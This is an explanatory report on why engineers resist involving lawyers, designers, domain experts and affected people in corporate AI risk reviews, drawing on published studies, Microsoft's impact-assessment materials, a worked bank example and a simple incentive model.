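# Getting engineers to accept non-engineers in AI risk review: causes of resistance and evidence on remedies

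## AI risk review inside companies and what buy-in means

An AI risk review is a company's set procedure for describing, judging and reducing the harms that an AI system may cause, both before and after release. These harms include unfair treatment, loss of privacy and safety failures. The review is part of responsible AI (RAI), an organisation's work to find and reduce such harms. Many reviews centre on an impact assessment, a document in which the team lists the system's uses, the people it affects, the possible harms and the planned remedies.

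Companies usually bring in lawyers, designers, ethicists, domain experts and sometimes affected members of the public to work on this document with engineers, because the person who trains a model usually doesn't know how a wrong answer affects a hospital patient or a borrower. These participants, called non-developers, help judge the system but don't build the model. Engineers often ignore them, or attend the meetings without changing anything afterward.

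In an invented example, six engineers and a product manager at a bank are building an assistant for loan customers, using a language model licensed from an outside supplier. Customers will type questions into the bank's app about repayment dates, fees and missed payments. The bank's rules require the team to review the assistant with a lawyer, a designer and a debt adviser from a local charity.

### The steps of a review

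Microsoft has published a 17-page form for this kind of review, the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), and instructions for filling it in, the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022). Both belong to an earlier version of the company's internal rulebook, which it re-engineered this year, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026). A Microsoft team today may therefore face different questions, but the sequence of steps still gives a good idea of what a review involves.

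AI risk review starts with intake, when the team tells somebody that the system exists. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes an intake in which employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and software then directs them to the requirements for the release's level of risk. Microsoft received nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for review between July 2025 and June 2026.

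How much review a system gets depends on its risk. Over the same year, Microsoft carried out more than 450 deeper reviews, which it calls Sensitive Use reviews. A system gets one if it could seriously affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, risk significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. On the 2022 form, Microsoft counts access to credit, and the terms of that credit, among life opportunities. The bank's assistant would probably qualify, since a customer who misunderstands a payment holiday could end up with a worse loan.

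The team then fills in the form, describing the system in plain language and naming each intended use, meaning who will use the system, for what, and where. It answers eight questions about each use. For the most important, it completes a table of stakeholders and the benefits and harms each might see. Microsoft's guide gives ten prompts for finding stakeholders, from end users to bystanders and hackers, and advises teams to try for at least one entry per prompt. Later parts of the form cover predictable failures, misuse, known limitations and training data. A bank that licenses its model may struggle with these parts. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2025), a study by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum of how organisations run these assessments, found that many have trouble getting the information they need from outside developers.

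Teams complete much of the form as a group. Microsoft tells them to plan to work together on intended uses, stakeholders and harms, fairness, adverse impact, and remedies, and to hold at least one session on each with colleagues of different expertise. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) divides such teamwork into three stages, in which participants generate possible impacts, organise them into groups, and then develop remedies.

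The guide's worked example shows why the discussion matters. A fictional system predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds. The team records that patients on low incomes may have a history of short stays for financial reasons. A model trained on that history would predict short stays for them even when they are very ill, so they might not get a bed. An engineer who didn't know why those patients went home early could easily miss this in the accuracy score, because the model would be predicting past behaviour correctly.

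At the bank, the engineers know what the model can do and where it fails, and the product manager knows the release plan. The lawyer can spot a reply that reads as a binding promise about a payment holiday. The designer can predict that a worried customer on a phone will skip the disclaimer. The debt adviser knows that people who ask to move a payment date by a week have often stopped paying other bills already, which no specification mentions. An assistant that answers only the literal question misses a chance to offer them help.

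Companies do not give these roles equal standing. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022), the rulebook behind the form, includes a goal on equal quality of service for different demographic groups. That goal requires a team to consult its attorney about trade-offs between fairness and performance, but only recommends involving user researchers, domain experts and members of the affected groups. The bank's team would therefore have to consult its lawyer but could leave out the debt adviser.

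To choose remedies, the team lists every harm in one table and matches each to a rulebook goal that prescribes a response. If no goal matches a harm, the team discusses it with colleagues and potential reviewers. The fictional hospital team plans to check whether the system performs differently for the low-income patients than for others, and to rethink the design if it does.

Under its 2022 rules, Microsoft wants all approvals in place before development starts. Each reviewer confirms that the document "benefitted from collaborative work and different expertise within the team". The sign-off table has a column for comments but no other place to record who objected or what the team did about it. If the system later misses one of its release criteria for human oversight, the team and the reviewers agree on a plan for managing the gap until someone closes it.

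After that, the team monitors the system and updates the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. Outside reports also inform this work. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases, according to the Microsoft transparency report.

The same report describes non-developers working on a real product, Copilot Health, which answers users' health questions. The product team and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI worried that people leave out important details, such as a long flight before calf pain began. The team designed the service to ask follow-up questions informed by clinical practice. More than 250 licensed clinicians, along with members of the public, took part in evaluations of the product. This is Microsoft's own account, and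 it omits which changes the clinicians prompted and how readily the engineers accepted them.

Figures for how many hours all this takes are surprisingly hard to find. Microsoft gives none in the template or the guide. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) estimates that documenting risks, remedies and emergency procedures for an audit of advanced AI would take one full-time person one to four weeks, but nobody timed the work. A rough calculation for the bank gives a similar order of magnitude. The Microsoft guide contains four marked group activities. If each takes one two-hour session with all ten people present, the meetings alone use 80 person-hours, of which the development team supplies 56. A second intended use would mean repeating the sessions on stakeholders and harms. These hours don't include writing up the results or building remedies, and building remedies may well take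 the most time.

### What counts as buy-in

Buy-in is willing and serious participation in a review. Participation is willing if team members would give the review some of their time even if nobody checked. It is serious if they treat a concern as something that might change the system, look into it, and then either act or tell the person who raised it why they didn't. A compulsory review can have buy-in, as long as compulsion isn't the only reason people take part. Buy-in also comes in degrees and can differ between engineers who work side by side.

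Awareness of responsible AI (RAI) is much easier to achieve than buy-in. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) defines awareness as recognising that RAI exists, matters and concerns the organisation, whether or not the person has to do any of it. The paper separates awareness from knowledge, meaning the skills to do the work, and from attitudes, meaning how much people value RAI against speed to market or model accuracy. Based on its reading of the literature, it concludes that awareness has risen since 2019. All six engineers at the bank might be able to explain why customers in arrears need careful treatment but still not turn up to meet the debt adviser. Training completion rates are also weak evidence of buy-in, such as Microsoft's report that 99% of employees completed a business conduct course in which responsible AI is a prominent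 topic.

Box-ticking means completing the steps of a review with the least possible thought. The bank's product manager fills in the stakeholder table alone, the night before it is due. Under stakeholders goes "customers", under benefits "faster answers", under harms "occasional errors". Every field has an entry and the reviewers sign. (When a whole company adopts the visible forms of a rule without changing the practice behind it, scholars call this symbolic compliance.)

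Adopting a tool is also different from buying into the review. Suppose the engineers run an automated test for offensive or biased replies on every new version of the assistant. The test is useful, and they may run it gladly, but if they never ask the debt adviser which customer questions belong in it, they have bought into only the tool. An engineer who has never heard the phrase "responsible AI" and never opens the testing tool might still buy into the review, for example by ringing the adviser every Friday to go through transcripts.

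Engineers can buy in to a risk review and still reject its recommendations. Suppose the debt adviser recommends that the assistant pass every customer who mentions a missed payment to a human. The engineers read 200 trial conversations and find that most of these customers had changed bank cards and wanted to update their details. They propose a narrower trigger and explain why. The adviser still thinks they are wrong, but the engineers have bought in because they took the recommendation seriously enough to test it and explain their objection. A team has not bought in if it accepts every recommendation on the spot, collects the signature, and puts the work at the bottom of a task list that nobody reads.

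An observer could tell most of these teams apart from records. Course completions and survey answers are evidence of awareness, and software logs are evidence of tool use. For buy-in, the observer would want to know:

- whether the first joint session took place while the design was still open, and which engineers came
- how many of the non-developers' concerns received a reply with a reason in it
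- whether any change to the assistant traces back to a concern, and whether it survived later releases
- whether the engineers contact the debt adviser on their next project, when no rule obliges them to

All but the last of these signs are fairly easy to fake once managers start counting them. For example, a team can make three trivial changes and log each as a response to the review. Design changes are also an imperfect measure for honest teams, since a careful review sometimes finds that the design was fine. Voluntary return is the most convincing sign, but it takes the longest to observe because somebody has to follow the team for months.

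### What the research consists of

Most evidence about how engineers respond to review comes from asking people. Deng and colleagues published the broadest literature survey of this evidence in August 2026, covering 161 empirical studies of responsible AI work in industry. They started with 45 papers they already knew, ran keyword searches in four computer science databases, and checked the first 300 results of each targeted search in databases such as PubMed and Web of Science. Then they followed citations in both directions until they found no new studies.

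The reviewers included only peer-reviewed papers from between 2018 and August 2025 that studied industry practitioners by an empirical method such as interviews, surveys or workshops. They excluded papers that only built or evaluated tools without human participants, and studies confined to public-sector developers, academics, crowdworkers or end users. These rules suit a survey of practice, but they would probably also exclude a study that measured buy-in only from company records, such as by counting how often a design changed after a risk review, because it would have no participants.

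Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Surveys were used in 28 and workshops in 26, and some studies combined methods. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks them questions as they do it, and two ran controlled experiments.

The participants are mostly Western. By one count in the review, about 80% of the papers include people from the United States, but another passage puts the American share at 38%, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. Nine papers include participants from Asia. Apart from some work from 2025, most of the studies concern older technology, predictive or traditional machine learning, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings carry over to generative AI. They call for research inside frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the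 stakes may produce different problems. The same uncertainty applies to the bank's assistant, because it uses a language model. Unlike a team with a credit-scoring model, its team can't list the outputs it has to worry about.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published papers that met its inclusion criteria, so they were partly reviewing their own work. Microsoft employees thus helped produce both the public template and the main survey of how such procedures fare. The review does not read as a defence of the industry. By its count, more than 120 of the papers describe companies giving responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Still, the people judging which themes matter work in the field, many of them at one company.

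The research relies heavily on interviews, which limits what anyone can say about causes. Interviews are good for finding reasons that no outsider would have guessed and for establishing that something happens, but poor for showing how often it happens or what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the bank's engineers tell a researcher that they skipped the debt adviser's session because of a deadline. The deadline may be the only reason, or they may have doubted that the adviser had anything to teach them and mentioned the deadline to be polite. They may not know themselves. To find out, the researcher could have some teams given an extra week and see whether they come.

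Who agrees to an interview can also bias the findings. An engineer who thinks risk review is a waste of time is unlikely to spend an hour talking about it, so the most resistant engineers are probably underrepresented in the samples. Many of the accounts of resistance come from RAI staff describing their colleagues. More studies that recruit in similar ways don't remove the problem, because their samples can all be biased in the same direction.

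An interview account is more trustworthy when it describes a specific event that documents could confirm, when the speaker has nothing to gain from telling it, or when engineers and non-developers tell the same story. Experiments would be more conclusive, but they need many comparable teams and a company willing to treat some of them differently. Deng and colleagues note that researchers have trouble even getting access to frontline practitioners.

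## Why developers think risk review does not concern them

Many developers skip or rush risk reviews because they believe their own project carries no risk worth discussing. They may agree that AI can harm people but think the harm happens in other people's systems. The most direct evidence of this belief comes from a company that let researchers sit in on its meetings.

### What researchers saw at one company

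*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes fieldwork from 2023 at a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI procedures. The researchers had planned to help improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but changed their plan when they saw how little the data scientists engaged with them.

Between April and November, the researchers observed three meetings of the governance team, which ran the RAI effort, as well as eight project meetings and four working sessions between a governance team member and a data scientist. They interviewed two members of the governance team and three data scientists from different projects, and had two informal conversations with developers. They observed about 22 hours of work and wrote more than 50 pages of notes.

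Even in project meetings that the governance team was invited to, responsible AI came up only once, in passing. Teams treated it as minor compared with client deadlines. One data scientist, filling in a system design template, skipped the sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part on tracing data sources, which helped with her immediate task. A developer said in an interview that she would use the risk templates only if the company made them mandatory. Another team filled in its templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist, after several project meetings, what concerns the project might raise, the data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

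To prevent this, the governance team coached the data scientists, explained the goals, supplied training materials, checked on progress and brought in outside help, including the researchers themselves. The data scientists still did the minimum, and only when their managers asked, so a lack of guidance was probably not the problem.

Nahar and colleagues studied a single organisation and advise care in generalising from it. The organisation did not allow recordings, so they relied on notes, which capture the gist of a conversation better than its wording. They also saw only meetings and working sessions, so they may have missed discussions of risk at people's desks. Because they were helping the governance team, they may have been inclined to see disengagement as the problem. But the presence of RAI researchers should have made people more likely to bring up risks, so the near silence is fairly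 good evidence of disengagement. It is harder to say whether the data scientist who saw no concerns was wrong. The researchers objected that the answer came without reflection, but they report no independent assessment of that project's risks.

### Why awareness has not ended dismissal

This fieldwork took place while awareness of responsible AI was rising across the industry. Deng and colleagues trace the change through their 161 studies. In those from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work before a researcher asked. In two of the studies, some said their work raised no such issues. Privacy was the main exception because of data protection laws, though developers associated it more with software in general than with AI. In later studies, people with no responsible AI role could usually explain why the subject matters. For instance,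 a larger share of practitioners called fairness important in a 2024 survey by Marie Oldfield than in a 2019 survey, although the two samples differed.

Vaast's *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (2025) comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, with 55 interviews of AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. Deng and colleagues describe the later round as a return to the same 26 practitioners, perhaps because only 26 people took part in both. By 2023 these practitioners perceived a broad shift toward treating AI ethics as important, regardless of their experience with responsible AI. Interviewing the same people twice rules out the possibility that the later sample contained keener ones, though those who agree to a second interview may be keener than those who don't. Developers may also notice a change in the industry without changing how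 they treat their current project.

That gap explains much of how developers can recognize the risks of AI in general yet dismiss them for their own project without contradicting themselves. Where they learn about responsible AI also matters. According to Deng and colleagues, many American and British practitioners first encountered it through company policies and public debate. An engineer at the bank who reads a policy announcement learns that the bank cares about responsible AI, but not what could go wrong with a loan assistant.

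Public debate may also lead developers to dismiss risk review. Nahar and colleagues conjecture that news coverage presents fairness as a matter of race and gender, so developers whose projects involve neither conclude that they have nothing to discuss and overlook privacy, safety and unfairness to other groups. The fieldwork did not test this conjecture, but if it is right, more coverage could make developers more aware of AI risk and also more likely to dismiss it in their own projects. For example, a developer who has read about biased hiring tools may see no risk in a stock forecast for a warehouse because the two systems look so different.

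The later part of the same project, an experiment with stories about AI harms, provides some evidence on individuals. In the conference version of the paper, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted the experiment's 29 participants by their attitudes to RAI. Nine were "learners", who had heard of fairness problems in the abstract but had little idea what one looks like in practice. Four of them did not at first recognise this gap. Another group, the "indifferents", may have endorsed RAI only in a general way, or because doing so is respectable. A survey would probably have counted people from both groups as aware.

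In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and de Souza Santos (2025) report a similar pattern from interviews with 26 practitioners in 23 countries. The practitioners recognised what fairness involves but often gave it low priority. Deadlines partly explain this, but they don't explain why a developer who has time to answer a question about risk would dismiss it immediately.

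### How modular software moves responsibility elsewhere

A developer can also see a possible harm but regard it as someone else's responsibility. Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large systems into modules, self-contained parts that hide their inner workings so that others can use them without understanding them. This makes it easier to divide the work, but it also limits what each person expects to know.

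For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged harms but thought that dealing with them was someone else's job, almost always someone outside their own team.

This was true however close developers were to the end user. An academic who had developed a general method for optimising models could think of no worrying uses beyond the abuses possible with any machine learning. One participant compared the work to making equipment that makes pipes, which a customer then turns into gun barrels. An engineer who assembled translation demos from open-source parts did not take full responsibility for the framework he had chosen, and expected the client who deployed the service to answer for biased translations. A technical lead at a company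 selling virtual reality services to defence customers was much closer to the users, but he was glad to have programme managers between him and them.

The translation engineer spoke of data that "was taken from official available sources", as if nobody had chosen it. Widder and Nafus often heard such phrasing and did not think the speakers were making excuses. *The ethical agency of AI developers*, a 2023 paper based on interviews with 40 developers, similarly concludes that developers often don't realise how many ethical decisions they make. Picking a framework without checking it for problems is one such decision, although it may feel like routine engineering.

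Responsibility also shifts between roles inside a company. A user researcher told Widder and Nafus that engineers often filled in the ethics assessments and that doing so "was not my role", even though he was the one who talked to customers. An engineer struggled with questions about secure storage that only IT staff could answer. A participant building a body scanner hesitated to answer questions about the wider product because doing so felt like overstepping his authority. In cases like these, a developer who says that part of a review doesn't concern them may be right, and the company should send those questions to someone else.

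The wider argument is partly sound too. The author of a free tool with 10,000 users can't follow what each of them does with it, and the bank's engineers can't inspect the training data of a model they license. But when everyone in the chain reasons this way, a risk can go untested. Suppose the supplier tests whether its model answers questions accurately, and the bank's engineers test whether the app displays the answers correctly. Both tests pass, but neither covers the debt adviser's point that a request to move a payment date can be a sign of wider money trouble.

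*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) identifies this kind of risk, which arises from interactions between components and may not appear until somebody uses the finished system. It also points out that suppliers may not know they have created a risk. It proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Without such a division and good records, each party can plausibly blame another, which *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls a "nobody's fault" environment.

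Developers usually have partial control over how their work is later used. One of Widder and Nafus's participants worked on tools for face detection, which determines whether an image contains a face. His team removed parts that would have made it too easy to build facial recognition, which determines whose face it is. Anyone could still train a recognition model, but it took more work. Widder and Nafus suggest that developers ask what their component makes easier or harder, instead of whether they control its use completely. They also suggest assigning each part of a model's documentation to people whose role lets them complete it, and having customers routinely question suppliers about training data. These proposals are sensible, but the interviews don't show whether they would change anyone's behaviour.

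The interviews predate most current language-model products, but *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still cites them to support the claim that people take responsibility only for the components they directly control.

### Testing the "no risk here" argument

A developer who says that a project raises no concerns might be reasoning like this:

1. Harm from AI means bias by race or gender.
2. My system does not touch race or gender.
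3. So a review of my system has nothing to find.

This argument is a reconstruction. Nobody in the 2023 fieldwork stated it explicitly, and the idea that developers equate harm with these two kinds of bias is a conjecture by Nahar and colleagues. Developers in other studies had different harms in mind. Those in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) thought mainly of physical injury, and nearly half of Widder and Nafus's participants mentioned privacy laws or similar rules. Developers could make the same argument from any short list of harms, and it would have the same weakness.

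**Equating harm with bias.** One of Widder and Nafus's participants worked on a team that a client had asked for "object tracking". In the client's training videos, she saw garment workers who worked from six in the morning until nine at night. The software would analyse their movements and record a worker taking a break as doing nothing. It could do this equally accurately for every race and gender and still make their lives worse, and greater accuracy would only catch more breaks. Her team kept putting the project off until the client withdrew. Her account is fairly credible, since she described a specific project and admitted that her team had stalled work their employer wanted done.

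**My system does not touch race or gender.** Developers sometimes try to make this true by withholding sensitive attributes from a model, an approach that Boufaied and colleagues list as "fairness through unawareness". But a model can treat a group badly without any data about who belongs to it. Nahar and colleagues open their paper with a story, written by a language model, about software that schedules lift repairs. The software relies on usage counts, so it delays maintenance on a rarely used lift in favour of busier ones. That lift is the accessibility lift, and it eventually breaks down while the only employee who uses it is inside. The story is fiction, so it illustrates how such harm can happen but not how often it does.

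The premise also depends on what a developer counts as "my system." The translation engineer did not expect anyone to try to prove his demos' output was biased, because clients looked at performance figures such as speed. But he built the demos to attract people who would use the same components in real services.

**A review has nothing to find.** This wouldn't follow even if both premises were true, because a review can also uncover problems that the developer doesn't know enough to suspect. A student building cancer detection software told Widder and Nafus that he couldn't judge how the amount of light affected his images, because he didn't know what the X-ray machine looked like or how people gathered the data. A radiographer could have explained this to him. A developer who is confident that there is nothing to find is relying on the same limited knowledge that the review is supposed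 to add to.

Still, some developers who call their project low-risk are right. For example, a model might predict when disks in a company's own data centre will fail, so that technicians can order spares. If the company keeps proper backups, a wrong prediction would mean some lost money and perhaps an evening of extra work. A day-long workshop with an ethicist would waste the engineers' time, and they would reasonably expect the next one to do the same. Exaggerated risks can do similar damage. Two participants in the story experiment called invented harms "a little far-fetched" and "very implausible", and Nahar and colleagues warn that unrealistic stories may make RAI in general seem less relevant.

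A project like the disk model deserves a short review. Three questions might be enough: who suffers if the model is wrong, whether the data describes people, and who else might reuse the model. Someone outside the team should read the answers, because the disk model and the lift model could share most of their code and differ mainly in who depends on the machine. A developer who reports no concerns should give a reason that a technician can check, such as that an error only delays a spare part. If the company later adapts the model to schedule repairs of hospital ventilators, that reason no longer applies and the team needs a fuller review.

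## Deadlines, rewards and the cost of review

A team can accept that its system might hurt people and that a review would make this less likely, and still skip the review. Suppose the bank's engineers believe everything the debt adviser tells them about missed payments, but their manager will judge them on whether the loan assistant launches in March. An afternoon with the adviser would take time away from the work that decides their bonuses. Explaining the risk again would achieve little, since they already believe in it.

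### When a review pays for the firm but not for the team

A small model shows how this can happen. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Call the cost of the review to the team *c*. The review lowers the chance of a serious harm by *p*, and that harm would cost the firm *L*. The team bears a share *s* of the firm's loss, through lost bonuses, weekends of emergency repairs and damaged reputations. The team may also get a direct gain *b*, for instance if the review improves the product. The firm gains from the review if

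*pL* > *c*

but the team joins willingly only if

*b* + *spL* > *c*.

Suppose *c* is $20,000, or 200 hours of work at $100 an hour. The bank's four joint sessions would use 56 of those hours, leaving 144 for writing up the results and building remedies. The review lowers the chance of harm by one percentage point, so *p* = 0.01. Let *L* = $5 million, *s* = 0.1 and *b* = 0. The firm expects to save $50,000, which is $30,000 more than the review costs. The team expects to save a tenth of that, $5,000, so taking part leaves it $15,000 worse off, and an engineer who accepts all these figures could still prefer to skip the review.

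The table shows where the firm and the team break even when one term moves and the others stay at their starting values.

| Term | Starting value | The firm gains if the term is | The team joins willingly if the term is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of review, *c* | $20,000 | below $50,000 | below $5,000 |
| Cut in the chance of harm, *p* | 0.01 | above 0.004 | above 0.04 |
| Firm's loss, *L* | $5 million | above $2 million | above $20 million |
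| Team's share, *s* | 0.1 | any value | above 0.4 |
| Team's direct gain, *b* | $0 | any value | above $15,000 |

When *b* is zero, the firm's break-even cost is always 1/*s* times the team's, or ten times here. The firm should therefore want any review that costs between $5,000 and $50,000, while the team should want to avoid it. Above $50,000, the team is right to resist even from the firm's point of view. The starting share of 0.1 is probably too high, because it implies that a $5 million loss would cost each of the seven people on the bank's development team about $71,000.

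A small *p* also makes it hard to learn the value of review from experience. In 99 projects out of 100, this review would make no difference to whether the harm happens. An engineer could skip reviews for a whole career without seeing a consequence, and reasonably come to feel that reviews don't matter.

Arguments that a review improves the product are meant to raise *b*, while penalties and launch gates make refusing a review worse for engineers. Much of what happens inside large companies seems to have the opposite effect on these terms.

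### Launch dates and late reviews

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account of these pressures in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They interviewed 25 people, of whom 21 had worked on responsible AI and four worked in machine learning without that focus. The interviewees' employers had from about 6,000 staff to hundreds of thousands, so the sample includes no startups. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. They also spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars, but they did not watch teams at work. Most of the findings about engineers therefore come from ethics workers' reports.

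In those reports, the ethics workers mostly described product teams as agreeable. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit (all names in the study are pseudonyms), said nobody was antagonistic to her suggestions, but teams felt "pressure to get this thing out". Other interviewees met defensive reactions, or teams that acknowledged a criticism and said they wouldn't act on it. People whose advice isn't followed have some reason to blame their colleagues' attitudes, so their account is more believable because so many of them blamed the schedule instead.

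Company leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money available before each date. Testing a model for fairness takes staff time, and relabelling a faulty dataset costs money. When nobody had set these resources aside, an ethics worker had to ask the product manager to pay for the work out of the project's budget. According to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an article based on the same research, the manager in charge sometimes refused when the ethics team asked to delay a launch to make a fix.

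Teams often consulted the ethics workers only after training a model, shortly before release. A late review raises *c*, the cost of the review, because the team has to reopen finished work. It also lowers *p*, the reduction in the chance of harm, because the best remedies are no longer feasible. Suppose a week before launch the cost has tripled to $60,000 and the review can cut the chance of harm by only 0.4 percentage points. The firm would then spend $60,000 to save an expected $20,000. A manager who has sat through such a review might conclude that reviews waste money, and the next team will delay its own review for as long as it can.

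Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought that very early involvement would remove most of the anger. This is plausible, but he was guessing how engineers would have felt. He also wondered why teams came to ethics review so late. Ali and colleagues suggest that companies run ethics and product work on separate logics, which keeps the two apart. A simpler explanation, based on the incentive model, is that an early review is less of a burden on the team than a late one, but skipping review is the least burden of all.

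### Metrics that reward other work

Many technology companies guide teams with a main measure, such as revenue or monthly users, often called a North Star metric. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, told Ali and colleagues that quarterly goals get in the way however much people want to do a good job. Someone had once told him that everything would change if the chief executive made an ethics measure one of the North Star metrics.

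Measures of this kind are hard to build. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that made its money from users' engagement, where his job was to find evidence that the company would lose more by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down to prevent harm. He saw no such concrete evidence while he was there, and by default the company kept building whatever raised engagement. In the model's terms, the company wanted proof that *pL* was greater than *c*. It could estimate *c* from its engagement figures, but *p* and *L* depended on events that hadn't happened yet.

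Engineers also have a fair complaint about reviews that set no clear target. When one ethics worker recommended tools for comparing a model's performance across demographic groups, engineers asked him what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%. Such questions often had no clear answer. But an engineer with a deadline needs to know when the work is finished, and a review without a target could take any amount of time. Some teams also feared that fairness work would make their models less accurate. Dave said he often heard this worry but hadn't seen it come true, though this is only one person's impression.

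Companies can change what they reward. Deng and colleagues found several recent studies in which good documentation of model evaluations had become part of some practitioners' performance targets. Some of the people Ali interviewed proposed bonuses for teams that make a product less biased or cancel one with a serious problem. In the model, a bonus just over $15,000 would be enough to persuade the team, and the firm would still come out almost $15,000 ahead. But it is hard to decide what to pay for, because a bonus for a completed assessment would also reward box-ticking. Even without bonuses, Ali is concerned that teams might tick the steps they are willing to take and ignore the ones that require deep thought, according to Stanford HAI.

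### Reorganisations and the risk of speaking up

The team's share of a loss, *s*, depends on the team still existing when the harm is discovered. Technology companies often reorganise teams, and James had three bosses in a three-month internship. He couldn't find out what earlier colleagues had tried, so he couldn't avoid repeating it. Reorganisations also broke up working relationships, which mattered a great deal to ethics workers because they had little formal authority and relied on persuasion.

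The interviews describe the effect on ethics workers, but engineers may be affected too. If half the bank's team expects to be on other projects by the time borrowers start complaining, *s* falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the team's expected saving falls to $2,500. The cost may also rise, because someone has to explain the assistant to a new reviewer.

A person who objects to a launch also takes on a risk that the rest of the team doesn't share. Sam said it was risky to argue loudly for slowing a product down. Dave, who had started his previous company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to be the one telling teams to stop a launch, with no protection if they took it badly. Many interviewees thought people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure. Some interviewees felt that even talking to the researchers was risky, and four declined to be recorded.

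OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how hard it can be for colleagues to judge that risk. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. One, Mikita Balesni, believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Another, Tomek Korbak, says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident. He says talking to METR was his job.

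The three were safety researchers, not outside advisers to an engineering team, and it is unclear from the public evidence who is right. But OpenAI did not explain in detail what they had done wrong, so an engineer watching this would struggle to tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and might have fewer of them than either side would want. The researchers fear that the company's messages about the firings have discouraged open disagreement about safety.

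### What the model leaves out

Some people join reviews even when the model predicts that they won't. An engineer who once fell behind on a loan might call the debt adviser in her lunch hour, and another might be too proud of his work to release something careless. It is more useful to apply the model only to teams without strong feelings about the review, because counting conviction and professional pride as part of *b* would make it fit any behaviour. Ali and colleagues found that conviction matters in practice, as ethics workers worked closely with people who cared and sometimes gave up on indifferent teams. As a result, how closely a company reviews a product depends partly on who is building it.

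The model also ignores harm to outsiders that the firm never pays for. Suppose a faulty answer about payment holidays costs the bank $1 million in complaints and repairs, and costs borrowers another $4 million that they never recover. With the same *p* and *c*, the bank expects to save $10,000 from a review that costs $20,000, so the bank and its engineers would agree to skip it. Including the borrowers' losses raises the expected saving to $50,000, which makes the review worth holding. Better bonuses inside the bank would not fix this, because the team's incentives already match the bank's.

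### Too few reviewers, and even fewer in startups

This work is a low priority well beyond the companies in Ali's sample. Deng and colleagues found the same complaint in 120-odd papers dating from 2019 to 2025, so it is unlikely to be a passing problem.

The low priority given to responsible AI is visible in its staffing. Deng and colleagues describe responsible AI teams as severely understaffed, especially in design, policy and user-facing roles. Companies tend to put software engineers and data scientists on core model development, which leaves few people with the technical skills to run fairness tests. Those who remain take on work outside their jobs, and several studies link this to burnout. Practitioners also report that colleagues avoid responsible AI because other projects offer more resources. Studies from 2024 and 2025 found some improvement as companies created dedicated roles,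 though the gap with product development is still large.

A shortage of reviewers means engineers wait longer for answers, and it gives them a reason not to ask. One of the four interviewees outside responsible AI, a director at a large technology company, bristled when Ali and colleagues asked whether he had ever consulted its fairness team. He said a small team couldn't keep auditing every product, which was probably true, and that launches already had their own reviews and metrics. He also credited good management for how rarely problems surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

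Other managers may not know there is anyone to consult. The researchers contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. That sample is far too small to give a rate, but it is odd that the other five had not.

Deng and colleagues find that startups have even more trouble supporting this work. In a 2021 study, people in startups and other small businesses recognised the value of checking their models for bias, but the pressure to survive left little room for it. The incentive model suggests that the problem differs from a large firm's. If four founders own the company and write the code themselves, *s* is close to 1, so the team's interests nearly match the firm's. But the 200-hour review would take more than a week of everyone's time. The company also can't lose more than it is worth.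 If it is worth $1 million, *L* is at most $1 million, however much its customers lose, and the review saves the company at most $10,000. Founders who care only about the company's money would skip the review, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

### What team cuts tell engineers

Publishing principles costs a company little, while reviewers' salaries are a continuing expense, so engineers have good reason to treat staffing as a better sign than principles of what their managers want. There seems to be no study of how engineers' participation changed after a company cut its reviewers, so the effect of the following cases has to be inferred.

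Meta provides the longest series of examples. Taylor (2022) reported in *Fortune* that the company was shutting its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for possible harms in its products, in a year when its shares had lost more than half their value. In May 2025, NPR obtained internal documents about plans to automate product risk reviews. Burleigh (2025) reported in *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* that up to 90% of the assessments people had carried out could be automated. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, but NPR's story, carried by the radio station WYSU (2025), noted that the documents showed the company was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people.

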